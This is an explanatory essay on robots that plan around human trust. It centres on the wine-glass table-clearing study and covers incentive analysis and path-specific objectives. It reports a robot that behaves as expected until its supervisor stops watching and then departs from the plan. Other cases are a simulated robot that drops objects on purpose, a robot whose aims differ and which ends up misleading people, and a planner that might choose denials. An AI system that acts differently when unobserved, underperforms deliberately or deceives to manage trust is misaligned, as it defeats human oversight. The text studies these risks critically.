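# Robots that build human trust before high-stakes actions, and whether this is manipulation

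## The wine glass case and the meaning of trust

In trust-aware planning, the software that chooses a robot's actions includes a model of the person working beside it. The model covers how much the person trusts the robot, how that trust changes, and how it affects what the person does. The planner can then choose actions both to get the job done and to change how much the person trusts the robot later.

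In the best-known example, from *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people cleared a table with a robot arm. The table held three plastic water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reached for one object at a time, and the person could let it continue or intervene by stopping it and picking up the object themselves. The arm could handle everything on the table, but people new to it did not know that, and some stopped it as it reached for the wine glass because they were afraid it would drop the glass.

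Chen and colleagues' planner, the trust-POMDP, gets round this by sending the robot to the bottles first, where a mistake does no harm, and leaving the glass until the planner's estimate of the person's trust has gone up. In their experiments, people intervened at the glass less often than with a robot that took the glass first.

Nobody tells the person anything false. The robot does lift the bottles, it can lift the glass, and letting it do so saves the person some work. But the planner has the robot lift the bottles first because watching this will change the person's attitude, and the person doesn't know that. Is this manipulation, a suspect kind of influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion? Philosophers disagree about exactly how to define manipulation. Even if they agreed, the answer would depend on what trust is and what sort of trust a person can gain from watching a robot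 lift three bottles.

The team reward is a score the designers set in advance for how well the joint task goes. The team gets 3 if the robot clears the glass, loses 9 if the robot breaks it and gets 0 if the person steps in. A policy is a rule for what the robot does in each situation, such as leaving the glass alone while estimated trust is low.

### Trust and reliance

People who study trust in robots often do not define it. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles and found that ten gave no definition and about ten others created their own. Six used the definition from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review of why people rely on machines too much or too little.

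Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. At the table, the person doesn't know whether the gripper will hold, and they could lose the glass. Without a possible loss, trust hardly matters. A sealed bottle does no damage if it falls on the floor, so Chen and colleagues expected people to let the robot take it even if they trusted the robot very little.

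Reliance is what the person does, such as staying put while the arm closes on the glass. Some earlier definitions did not distinguish it from trust. Lee and See separated the two using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust alone doesn't determine whether a person relies on the robot. Someone who trusts the robot may still pick up the glass because they happen to be standing next to it, and someone who doubts the robot may let it go ahead because their hands are full of plates. This makes trust harder for the planner to estimate, because it observes only whether the person steps in.

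### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

A robot's trustworthiness is its actual ability and aims, whatever the person believes about them. An arm with a worn gripper is therefore less trustworthy with a wine glass, even if everyone in the room trusts it.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches the robot's trustworthiness. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against the machine's capability. They call trust above the line overtrust and trust below it distrust, though "undertrust" fits the wine glass case better, since a person who stops the arm may not suspect it of anything. Both errors have done damage outside the laboratory. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error and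 rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Letting the robot try to handle the wine glass earns the team 3 points if it succeeds and loses 9 if it fails. If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, the average is 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 9, which beats the 0 for intervening only when *p* is above three quarters. A person who feels sure of an arm that drops half the glasses overtrusts it, and the team loses 3 points on average each time they let it go ahead. The people in the experiment who feared for the glass undertrusted the arm, which never dropped one, and the team gave up 3 points each time they stopped it.

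That calculation considers only how much the person trusts the robot, but what they trust it to do also matters. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that is tied to the separate things a machine does. Someone with very specific trust would watch three bottles go safely into the tray, conclude that the robot is good with bottles, and still reach out to protect the glass. The trust-building strategy works only if trust carries over from one object to another. Chen and colleagues assume that it does by modeling trust as a single number for the whole robot, which they list among the limitations of their work.

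People can also trust a robot the right amount by luck. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, reports that philosophers distinguish well-grounded trust, their term for calibrated trust, from justified trust, which requires some indication to support it. If I trust the arm as much as it deserves, but only because I like its colour, my trust is calibrated but unjustified. So showing that people's trust is calibrated doesn't establish that they had good grounds for it.

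### Ability and aims

A robot could have a perfect grip and be carrying the glass to the bin. Trust in what a robot can do is separate from trust in what it is trying to do, and the standard way of dividing them comes from research on people in organisations. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, named three things that make someone seem worth trusting:

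- Ability is the set of skills that lets someone get things done in a particular domain.
- Benevolence is how far the person doing the trusting believes that the other wants to do them good, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is the perception that the other sticks to principles the truster finds acceptable.

They argued that each can vary without the others. Their example is a would-be mentor at work who has a spotless reputation and outstanding skill but no particular attachment to the junior employee. The employee might not tell this person about an embarrassing mistake, since the mentor might use the information to benefit the company at the employee's expense. A devoted mentor who does not know how the organisation works could also wreck the employee's career while trying to help.

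For the table-clearing arm, ability is mostly grip. Benevolence is whether its team reward measures what the person wants, and integrity is whether it follows rules the person accepts, such as stopping when someone raises a hand. Together, these two can loosely be called the arm's aims. Lee and See make a similar division for machines, between performance (what the automation does), process (how it works), and purpose (why its designers built it).

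Chen and colleagues explicitly deal only with trust in the robot's ability. They assume that the human and the robot share the same measure of success and that people will not expect the robot to deceive them, so trust depends mainly on how capable the robot seems. Their questionnaire has four questions, which cover how predictable the robot is, how far people can count on it to do its job, whether it will cope with similar situations, and how much they trust it overall. None is about the robot's aims. Seeing the robot lift three bottles gives people some evidence about its gripper, but almost none about what it will do with the glass after picking it up.

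### Whether anyone can trust a robot

Philosophers often want more from the word. The philosopher Annette Baier (1986), in *Trust and Antitrust*, asked what separates trusting people from merely relying on them, and her answer was that trust is reliance on their good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because his habits had nothing to do with them. Someone who trusts takes a bigger risk, that of being "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". (Baier's mere reliance is a way of depending on somebody, and so it differs from reliance in Lee and See's sense, which is a piece of behaviour.)

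A robot arm has no good will in any ordinary sense, so on Baier's account people could only rely on it, not trust it. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue from sociology that a robot can disappoint people, because it malfunctions or because they overestimated it, but cannot betray them, since betrayal requires self-interest and an intention to harm. A robot also cannot trust people back or owe them decent treatment. They write that a sociologist could well conclude that roboticists who think they are studying trust are studying something else.

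Betrayal may be too strict a test for trust, though. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, a philosophy paper, points out that most of the literature has dropped Baier's qualification "or at least let down". If your climbing partner lets go of the rope, your trust has failed you, but you don't feel betrayed as you fall. The paper proposes that to trust someone is to make yourself reliant on them within a joint enterprise. Clearing a table together looks like a joint enterprise, if a robot can take part in one, which is part of what people disagree about.

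People still treat robots as though the fuller kind of trust applied. Wacquez and colleagues cite studies in which people projected normative expectations onto robots and reacted to a breach much as they would with a human. They propose a broader notion of trust as a way of engaging with any situation. *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025) calls the result trust without trustworthiness, meaning that users develop something like interpersonal trust in a machine that cannot be trustworthy or untrustworthy in the moral sense. It advises against trusting social robots for now, because they could do harm and it may be unclear who is responsible for putting that harm right. By contrast, Safdari argues in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations* that mere reliability fails to explain what people's dealings with robots are like.

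These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the sceptics are mostly describing what a robot is, while Safdari is describing what goes on in the person. Lee and See's definition is enough for planning around a wine glass, since a person can expect help from an arm and can be wrong about it. The fuller sense of trust still matters for judging the strategy. If a person comes away from the bottles feeling that the arm means well by them, they are mistaken, however good its grip, because any good will would be the designers' and not the arm's.

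### Five versions of the case

The original case holds fixed the robot's ability, its silence, whether it raises or lowers trust, and its aims. Varying these gives five cases to compare.

- *The able robot that moves bottles first.* This is the original. The arm can lift everything, the team reward scores what the person wants, and the robot moves the bottles first to raise trust that is too low. It does not explain itself.

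- *The able robot that announces what it is doing and why.* The arm and the order are the same, but before the first bottle the robot tells the person that it is starting with the bottles so that they will be readier to let it take the glass. Chen and colleagues did not try this, as their arm could not speak.

- *The unreliable robot that moves bottles first.* The arm is fine with bottles and often drops glasses, so the bottles build trust that the person would be better off without. The trust-POMDP did not behave like this. When Chen and colleagues simulated an arm with a 90 per cent chance of failing at the glass, the planner sent it to the glass straight away, while the person was still likely to step in. A designer could get the bad version by overstating the arm's ability to the planner, or by leaving breakages out of the reward.

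- *The robot that drops bottles on purpose.* Again the arm is bad with glasses, but this time the person trusts it too much. The robot fumbles bottles it could have lifted, the person grows wary, and when the arm goes for the glass they take over. Chen and colleagues' planner came up with this in simulation, and they did not try it on people.

- *The robot whose aims differ from the person's.* The grip may be excellent. The trouble is that the robot's reward scores something the person does not want, such as getting the glass into a dishwasher that will ruin it, and the person does not know this. Chen and colleagues rule the case out by assumption. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) takes it up directly, with a mathematical model in which a robot that has a different objective, and that plans around a trusting person, can end up choosing misleading actions without anyone having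 programmed it to mislead.

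## How a robot plans around a person's trust

To work out that a robot should move the bottles first so that the person will trust it with the glass, a planner has to estimate how much the person trusts the robot, predict how each move will change that trust, and weigh the change against the points available now. The trust-POMDP does this using a standard method for planning under uncertainty, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process breaks a task into steps. At each step the world is in some state, someone acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and a reward follows. "Partially observable" means that the planner cannot see the whole state and has to estimate the rest.

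The planner can observe which objects are left on the table, but not the person's trust, which Chen and colleagues represent as a whole number from 1 to 7. After each object, the planner records whether the person stayed put or intervened, and the outcome.

What someone does at the fifth object could depend on everything they saw at the first four, and the number of possible histories grows quickly. Chen and colleagues avoid tracking these histories by using only the trust number. The planner therefore makes the same predictions about two people at trust level 5, even if one got there by watching the arm lift three bottles and the other liked robots from the start.

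### How trust changes

With each object, the robot succeeds, the robot fails, or the person intervenes. The model predicts the person's new trust level with a bell curve centred on

α × (old trust) + β

α, β and the width of the curve depend on the object and what happened to it, so lifting a glass can change trust by a different amount than lifting a bottle.

To find these values, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and got usable data from 222. They told each person how many points every outcome was worth. For each object, the person watched a video of the arm reaching for it, chose whether to intervene, watched what followed and filled in the trust questionnaire. The robot took the objects in a random order in half the trials, and in the other half it followed one of a few preset orders, chosen to provide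 enough data on taking the glass early and taking it late. One group of participants saw a robot that always succeeded, and another saw one that failed most of the time.

Trust rose when people let the robot go ahead and it succeeded, and fell when it failed. Failures lowered trust more when it was high, and successes raised it more when it was low. When people intervened, trust stayed the same or fell slightly. So when a person intervenes at the glass, the team gives up the 3 points and misses a chance to build trust, because the person never sees the robot lift a glass.

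### Whether the person steps in

The team reward for the other objects follows the same pattern as for the glass, with smaller numbers:

| | Bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot loses points for dropping a can because the fish spills on the floor. A success always scores higher than an intervention because Chen and colleagues assume that saving the person effort has value. Someone who would rather carry their own wine glass might score these outcomes differently.

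The person's choice depends on *b*, how likely they think the robot is to succeed with the object it is reaching for. Staying put is worth, on average, *b* times the reward for success plus (1 − *b*) times the reward for failure. Intervening is worth 0. People do not stick strictly to the three-quarters threshold for the glass, so the model turns the average into a probability:

chance of staying put = *S*(*b* × success reward + (1 − *b*) × failure reward)

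*S* is the sigmoid function, *S*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). It gives one half when *x* is 0, climbs towards 1 as *x* grows, and falls towards 0 as *x* becomes more negative.

If someone thinks the robot has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding with any object, the average for the glass is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−9) = −1.8. The chance that they stay put is the sigmoid of −1.8, about 0.14, so they will probably stop the arm. For a bottle, the average is 0.6 and the chance of staying put is about 0.65. If their confidence rises to 90 per cent, the average for the glass becomes 1.8 and the chance of staying put rises to 0.86, while the chance for the bottle barely changes. The table below also shows each chance multiplied by the reward for success, which gives the points the team can expect from a robot that never drops anything.

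| | Stays put, *b* = 0.6 | Stays put, *b* = 0.9 | Expected points, *b* = 0.6 | Expected points, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Can | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Glass | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 2.57 |

Using one *b* for every object simplifies the arithmetic. In the full model, *b* is a sigmoid of trust, *S*(γ × trust + η), and γ and η have separate values for each object. Someone at trust level 4 can therefore think the robot is good with bottles but bad with glasses. But the model represents what they learn from the bottles as a change in a single trust number, so it also affects what they expect with the other objects.

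The rule is also a little odd when the stakes are low. Even a person who is certain that the robot can lift a bottle (*b* = 1) has only a 73 per cent chance of staying put, since the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73. So the model always predicts that at least about a quarter of people will step in when the robot reaches for the bottle, however much they trust it.

### Estimating trust from what people do

The planner keeps a probability for each of the seven trust levels and revises them after every step. It first applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each level by how likely someone at that level was to do what the person just did, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Then it shifts the probabilities to allow for what the person has just seen the robot do.

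The numbers above show how much the planner can learn from each object. Suppose a person is equally likely to be cautious, with *b* at 0.6, or confident, with *b* at 0.9. If the arm goes for the glass and the person lets it, the probability that they are confident rises from 50 per cent to 86 per cent. If they let it take the can, the probability rises to 67 per cent. If they let it take a bottle, it rises only to 52 per cent, because cautious and confident people behave almost alike when nothing can break.

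Moving bottles is a safe way to raise a person's trust but a poor way to measure it. When the planner raises its trust estimate after three bottles, most of the increase comes from the learned rule that successes build trust, and very little comes from the person's own behavior. If someone's trust doesn't respond to bottles, the planner is unlikely to detect this until the arm reaches for the can or the glass.

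### Why the glass comes last

The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected team reward over the whole task. It multiplies rewards by 0.99 for each step of delay, so earlier points count slightly more. A program called SARSOP computes the policy before the task begins. The policy specifies which object the robot should reach for, given what is left on the table and the current estimate of trust. This takes so much computing that Chen and colleagues put the limit for their method at about nine objects. For larger tasks, they suggest planning one step at a time during the task.

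When *b* rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the glass gains more than 2 expected points, the can gains 0.8 and a bottle gains less than 0.1. If trust is bound to be low at the start, the team therefore loses least by starting with the bottles.

As a rough example, suppose *b* is 0.6 for the first three objects and 0.9 for the last two. The team can expect about 6.1 of a possible 8 points if the robot moves the three bottles first, then the can, then the glass, and about 3.3 if it moves the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. The glass-first estimate is generous because it assumes that trust grows equally in both orders. In the learned model, a person who stops the arm at the glass and the can has seen no successes by the third step, so their trust has stayed the same or dropped.

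The team reward has no term for trust. The planner raises trust when that leads to more points later, and if its estimate of the person's trust is already high enough, the robot can reach for the glass right away. When Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that was bad at handling glasses, the same calculation sometimes favoured lowering trust.

### The tests with people

Chen and colleagues compared the trust-POMDP with a "myopic" robot, whose model of the person holds *b* constant. The myopic robot took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles, while the trust-POMDP robot took the bottles first and the glass last. Both robots succeeded every time they were allowed to try. Participants filled in the trust questionnaire throughout, but the planner never saw their answers and relied on its own estimate of their trust.

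In the online test, 201 people watched videos of the robot, 101 with the trust-POMDP and 100 with the myopic policy. The trust-POMDP teams scored 0.4 standard deviations higher, a moderate gap (*F*(1, 199) = 7.81, *p* = 0.006). If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about six times in a thousand. With the trust-POMDP robot, people intervened 54 per cent less often at the can and 31 per cent less often at the glass than with the myopic robot.

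The other test used a real arm and 20 people, ten with each policy, who could press a button to stop the arm and then move the object themselves. The trust-POMDP teams again scored higher (*F*(1, 18) = 11.22, *p* = 0.004), this time by 1.5 standard deviations. Nobody intervened at the can, and the trust-POMDP robot had 71 per cent fewer interventions at the glass. With ten people in each group, that figure fits only if seven people stopped the myopic robot at the glass and two stopped the trust-POMDP robot. Chen and colleagues think the effect was larger in person because some online participants were not paying full attention, and because watching a video of a robot differs from working with a real one. Groups this small also give very rough estimates of effect size.

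### How much of the improvement comes from modelling trust

The results are good evidence that people interfere less when the robot starts with the bottles, but weaker evidence that a robot needs to estimate trust. A robot programmed to always move the bottles, then the can, then the glass would have followed the same order as the trust-POMDP and presumably scored about as well, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

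The myopic robot was also a weak baseline. Its model of the person assumes that the chance of an intervention at each object doesn't depend on what came before, so every order earns the same total reward apart from the small discount for delay. It took the glass first, which is about the worst choice with someone who is nervous about the glass, because it calculated that starting with the bottles would earn only about a tenth of a point less.

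The trust model's fit to people's choices provides some direct evidence for it. Chen and colleagues compared it with a version in which *b* is fixed for each object, using the log-likelihood, which is higher (less negative) when a model makes the observed choices more probable. The trust-based model scored −153.37 and the fixed one −156.40. They attributed both models' low scores to large differences between people. The gap is small, and the trust-based model has at least three more adjustable numbers, which help a model fit whether or not it is right. A common correction, the Akaike criterion, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each extra number, which would cancel nearly all of the gain.

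It is also unclear how many people those scores are based on. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, an earlier and shorter account of the same tests, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) learned the model from only 76 people, all of whom saw a robot that always succeeded. The later version adds the people who saw failures, for a total of 222, yet it reports the same two log-likelihoods and test results. So the robot in the tests probably used a model learned from the 76.

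The tests were also limited because the robot never failed, though the participants did not know this. With a perfect robot, people cannot be too trusting, and every intervention wastes points. The tests could show that the planner corrects undertrust, but not whether the same strategy would make people overtrust a robot that sometimes drops things.

### The primacy effect

Average trust at the end did not differ significantly between the trust-POMDP and myopic groups. This is surprising if the trust-POMDP works by building trust, especially since people stopped the myopic robot more often and so saw it succeed less.

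Chen and colleagues explain this by the primacy effect, a bias in which people give a performer more credit for early successes than for late ones. They found that the same success raised trust more when it came near the start, most clearly for the can and the glass in the test with the real arm. Many people stopped the myopic robot at the glass and learned nothing from it. Those who let it continue saw it handle the hardest object on the table straight away, and their trust rose a lot. On average, these large gains made up for the lack of gains among the people who stopped it.

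They then built this into the planner by learning separate values of α and β for the first two steps and the last three, using the trust ratings from the real-arm test. The new policy moved the can from fourth place to second, since lifting it early builds more trust than lifting it late. They show a simulated run of this planner but do not report testing it with people. The learned values also come from only 20 participants, some of whom had stopped the robot at these same objects.

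The flat result for average trust suggests that the planner's main contribution was timing, and it may not have produced any more trust than the myopic robot did. How a person responds when the robot reaches for the glass depends on how much they trust it at that moment. The myopic robot reached for the glass at the first step, before the person had seen anything, and the trust-POMDP robot reached for it at the fifth. Two groups can therefore have very similar trust overall and still respond differently, because one robot waited until trust had grown. That makes the strategy look a little less like working on someone's attitude and a little more like waiting for a good moment, although the planner did consider the effect on trust when it chose the order.

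### Doing what people expect until they stop watching

The person at the table always watches the robot, but often the main effect of trust is that people stop watching. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) presents a planner built around this effect. The robot works under a supervisor who can monitor it or do something else, and who understands the task differently from the robot. In one example, a Mars rover can carry soil, rock and metal samples all at once, but the astronaut supervising it thinks it has to empty its store each time. The rover can follow the long plan the astronaut expects or a shorter one that will look like a mistake.

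The planner divides trust into levels (four in the experiments by Zahedi and colleagues) and assumes the robot knows the supervisor's level, for example by asking. Each level has a probability that the supervisor will be watching. Following the expected plan raises trust by one level. If the robot takes the more efficient but surprising plan and nobody is watching, trust also rises, because the supervisor learns only that the job got done. If the supervisor is watching, they may stop the robot, and the team then incurs a penalty for the abandoned work and for missing the goal. In the version Zahedi and colleagues ran, a supervisor who saw the surprising plan always lost a level of trust.

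In most of the settings, the robot's best policy was to follow the plan the person expected at the three lower levels of trust and the lower-cost plan at the highest level. In the rover example, starting from the lowest level of trust, this policy had an expected long-run cost of about 179, compared with 416 for always doing what the astronaut expected.

They tested the policy on 79 people, nearly all students, who supervised a simulated robot running office errands such as fetching coffee. People saw a different map from the robot's, so its shortest route often looked wrong to them. In each of ten rounds, they could either watch the robot or earn 100 extra points by labelling images, but they lost 200 if the robot failed while they weren't watching. In the other conditions, the robot always took the expected route, always took the shortest route, or chose at random.

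By the end, people trusted the trust-aware robot more than the random robot (0.74 against 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, *p* = 0.032) and the robot that always took the route requiring the least work (0.39, *p* = 0.0008). Trust grew somewhat faster with the robot that always did what people expected, but the difference was not significant. Zahedi and colleagues also report that the combined total of the robot's work and people's watching time was much lower with the trust-aware robot than with the always-expected robot. The size of that difference is hard to judge. They give averages of 156 and 3,170, with a standard deviation of 4,045 for the larger one, and a *t* statistic of 9.63, which is impossible given those numbers and so few people. They also excluded anyone who had watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, which removed the people most willing to leave it unwatched.

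Using data from the other three conditions, Zahedi and colleagues estimated how often people monitored the robot at each level of trust. People at the lowest level monitored it 72 per cent of the time, compared with 64 and 52 per cent at the next two levels and 23 per cent at the highest.

When the arm at the table lifts bottles, it gives the person some evidence about how it will handle the glass, and the person is still there to see what happens. Zahedi and colleagues' robot instead builds trust by behaving one way, then uses that trust to behave another way when the supervisor is least likely to notice. If the more efficient route does get the coffee delivered, the supervisor loses nothing and has more time for other work. But this depends on the robot having the task right, which Zahedi and colleagues assume. They acknowledge that a robot can be wrong about its task, and suggest that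 one with doubts should assign a large penalty to the chance of failing unwatched, which could stop it from building complete trust.

### Newer planners

In several later systems, the robot can do more about low trust than choose the order of its jobs. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) describes a simulated robot that can ask for help as it picks objects off grocery shelves, some of them cluttered. A supervisor watches through cameras and can take over with a joystick. The planner is a trust-POMDP with only two levels of trust, high and low. A success earns 3 points, a request for help earns 1, an intervention earns 0 and a failure loses 4.

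If the supervisor will certainly let the robot try, an attempt that succeeds with probability *p* is worth 7*p* − 4 on average, which beats asking for help when *p* is above about 0.71. If the supervisor steps in half the time, the attempt is worth half as much, so *p* has to be above about 0.86. Low trust therefore makes asking for help more attractive, even if the robot's ability is unchanged.

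Mangalindan and colleagues fitted the model to people's behaviour in one experiment and tested the resulting policy in another, where it did better than the best policy that ignored trust. They also estimated that asking for help on the cluttered shelves can raise trust. So a robot that might fail at a hard job can avoid the failure and gain trust by asking for help, and the supervisor learns from the request that the job is hard for the robot. The wine-glass robot could not ask for help, and in the tests with people it could only choose which object to reach for next.

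A robot can also talk to people after something has gone wrong. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) studies how apologies, promises, explanations and denials affect people's trust after a failed delivery, and fits a model in which trust depends on both the robot's performance and what it tells people. A planner could use a model like this to choose the robot's messages, but if it picked whichever message protected trust best, it could choose a denial.

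*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust high enough for the task rather than as high as possible. The amount needed changes during a mission, for instance when a team searching a dangerous building moves to a riskier part of it. The robot would estimate people's trust from their behaviour as they work and adjust its own behaviour in response. It would also give people more control over decisions that depend on human values. The framework is still an outline, with some early experimental work on measuring trust, and has not yet been tried as a complete planner.

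Like a satisficing robot, the trust-POMDP avoids maximising trust for its own sake, but the two require designers to specify different things. Chen and colleagues had to put a number on every outcome, including a broken glass, and the right amount of trust followed from those numbers. Designers of a satisficing robot have to decide how much trust is enough for each situation, which may be just as hard to get right.

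Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, go further and do not try to build trust at all. Their planner is for a self-driving car that meets a human driver at a junction. The car plans either to go or to stop, and it can signal by nudging forward. Beforehand, the car's makers publicly commit to a rule for how often it will nudge when it plans to go and how often when it plans to stop. A driver who knows the rule can work out how strongly a nudge indicates what the car plans to do. This set-up comes from economics, where it is called Bayesian persuasion.

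In their model, trust is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the driver takes the signal into account. At 0 the driver ignores it and keeps their original belief, at 1 they update fully, and in between their new belief is a weighted average of the two. So below some minimum level of trust, no signal can change what the driver does. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the car will go. Driving on without looking scores 1 if the car stops and −4 if it goes, while driving cautiously scores −1 if the car stops and 0 if it goes. Without a signal, driving on is better by 0.8 points on average. If a nudge proved that the car was going, caution would be better by 4 points. The nudge therefore changes the driver's mind only if trust is at least 0.8/(0.8 + 4), or about 0.17.

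The car can use this result without raising anyone's trust, because the planner takes the driver's trust as given and calculates whether a signal is worth sending. Peng and colleagues present this as a transparent alternative to methods that drivers may find manipulative. So far they have tested it only in simulation, where it prevented collisions, and with trust fixed and known in advance, whereas the trust-POMDP has to estimate trust. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) object that the method assumes a driver who never changes, although people who meet the same car every morning will keep revising their opinion of it. BAIT's planner balances influence over drivers against their trust across repeated lane merges.

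## Shaping trust and optimising a fixed objective

A robot can shape people's trust while optimising a fixed objective. The trust-POMDP, for example, maximises a fixed team reward, and Chen and colleagues gave the same reward to the myopic robot they used for comparison. The two robots differ in how they model the person.

### Three robots with the same reward

An intermediate robot is also possible, though Chen and colleagues did not build one. It would estimate the person's trust from their behaviour and use the estimate to predict what the person will do, but it would plan as if that trust would not change.

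| Robot | Model of the person | What decides the order |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Each object has a fixed chance of an intervention | Discounting |
| Constant-trust | The chance depends on trust, which the robot estimates but treats as fixed | Discounting |
| Trust-POMDP | The chance depends on trust, which the robot's actions can change | Almost entirely the effect on trust |

Suppose the person always thinks the robot has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding with any object. Because this trust never changes, the expected points worked out earlier for each object don't depend on when the robot reaches for it. Every order therefore adds up to about 3.2 points for an arm that never drops anything.

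The orders differ in value only because of the discount, which slightly favours collecting the larger expected rewards first. At 60 per cent confidence, the best order beats the worst by less than 0.02 points. At 90 per cent, taking the glass first beats taking it last by about 0.09 points.

A better estimate of trust would not help the constant-trust robot much either, because it has to reach for all five objects regardless. Robots have more choice in other tasks. The grocery robot can ask for help and the self-driving car can signal, so both could make good use of an estimate without trying to change anyone's trust.

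The order matters a great deal once trust can grow. In the earlier rough example, where the person's confidence rose from 60 to 90 per cent after three objects, bottles-first earned nearly 3 points more than glass-first, about thirty times the largest discounting effect above. Chen and colleagues' planner went from glass-first to bottles-first because of the change it predicted in people's trust.

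The order alone doesn't prove this, though. If the person's confidence were stuck at 50 per cent, the expected rewards would be 0.62 for a bottle, 0.54 for the can and 0.14 for the glass, and the constant-trust robot would also go from bottles to can to glass, to gain about 0.02 points. An observer couldn't tell the two robots apart without access to their planners, where the discount could be switched off. All 20 possible orders would then score the same for the constant-trust robot, but leaving the glass until later would still score higher for the trust-POMDP.

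### Trust as a means to the reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a precise way to describe this difference. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the designers mark which points are decisions and which are rewards. One route through the table-clearing problem looks like this:

robot lifts bottles → person's trust → person lets the robot take the glass → team reward

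Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable if an agent can affect its reward by way of that variable. To test for one, start with an optimal policy. Then suppose that the variable alone changes to the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while the decision's other effects stay as they were. In symbols, with *U* for the total reward and *X* for the variable, there is an incentive if, for every optimal policy,

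E[*U* with *X* set to its value under *d*] ≠ E[*U*]

where E means the average over everything uncertain, given what the agent can observe when it decides.

Suppose the robot lifts the three bottles off the table as usual, but the person's trust ends up at the level it would have reached if they had stopped the robot at every object. The robot still earns its points for the bottles. But if the person's confidence is 60 per cent instead of 90, the glass is worth 0.43 expected points instead of 2.57. The change in trust changes the reward, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on trust.

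Everitt and colleagues also prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when some path of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to a reward. The diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The incentive's strength depends on the probabilities and rewards. For example, if a person would never let any robot touch a glass, the path through trust to the glass would give the robot no incentive to influence trust.

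Changing trust as a side effect does not count as shaping it. The myopic robot also changed people's trust, but its model did not include any effect of its actions on trust, so those changes played no part in choosing its policy.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intentions from incentives. Intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, while a control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. The gap is small with the trust-POMDP, because the robot takes the predicted change in trust into account when it chooses the next object. Whether this amounts to an intention to manipulate depends on what counts as manipulation.

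Having an incentive to shape people's trust doesn't make the robot's behaviour wrong. A maths teacher who starts with easy problems so that the class will attempt the hard ones has the same kind of incentive to shape the pupils' confidence.

### Taking the incentive away

If designers decided that a robot should not use trust as a means, they could change how it calculates its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates its method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary reward-maximising agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points.

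A path-specific objective counts only the effects that reach the reward by permitted routes. Here the agent computes its reward as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Barging then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path and gets 1 point. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, since the method only stops it from planning to use the person's position.

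Farquhar and colleagues intend this for what they call delicate parts of the world, where a reward is hard to write down and deliberate influence could easily do harm. Their examples include people's political beliefs. The designers choose the delicate part and what the agent should assume about it. The simplest option is to assume it stays at its current value. For trust at the table, this gives the constant-trust robot.

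Such a robot would have no reason to build trust by taking the bottles first, or to drop them on purpose. But if it took the glass first with a nervous person, the team could expect about 3.3 points in the rough example, instead of 6.1. The person would bear some of that loss, because they would carry a glass and a can that the arm could have carried safely.

Farquhar and colleagues consider another option more principled, in which the agent predicts how the delicate part would change under some default policy and plans around that prediction. They do not discuss trust in robots, but the default here could be to take objects in a random order. Trust would usually rise under that policy too, since the person would see the arm succeed. A robot planning around this forecast would treat trust as rising over time whatever it does now, so it could still save the glass for the end.

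So it might be possible to remove the incentive to raise trust and keep the order. The robot would wait for trust to rise without being rewarded for raising it. This version avoids the objection that the original robot treats a person's attitude as a tool, but it doesn't address an objection to what happens to the person, who sees the same bottles in the same order and ends up with the same trust.

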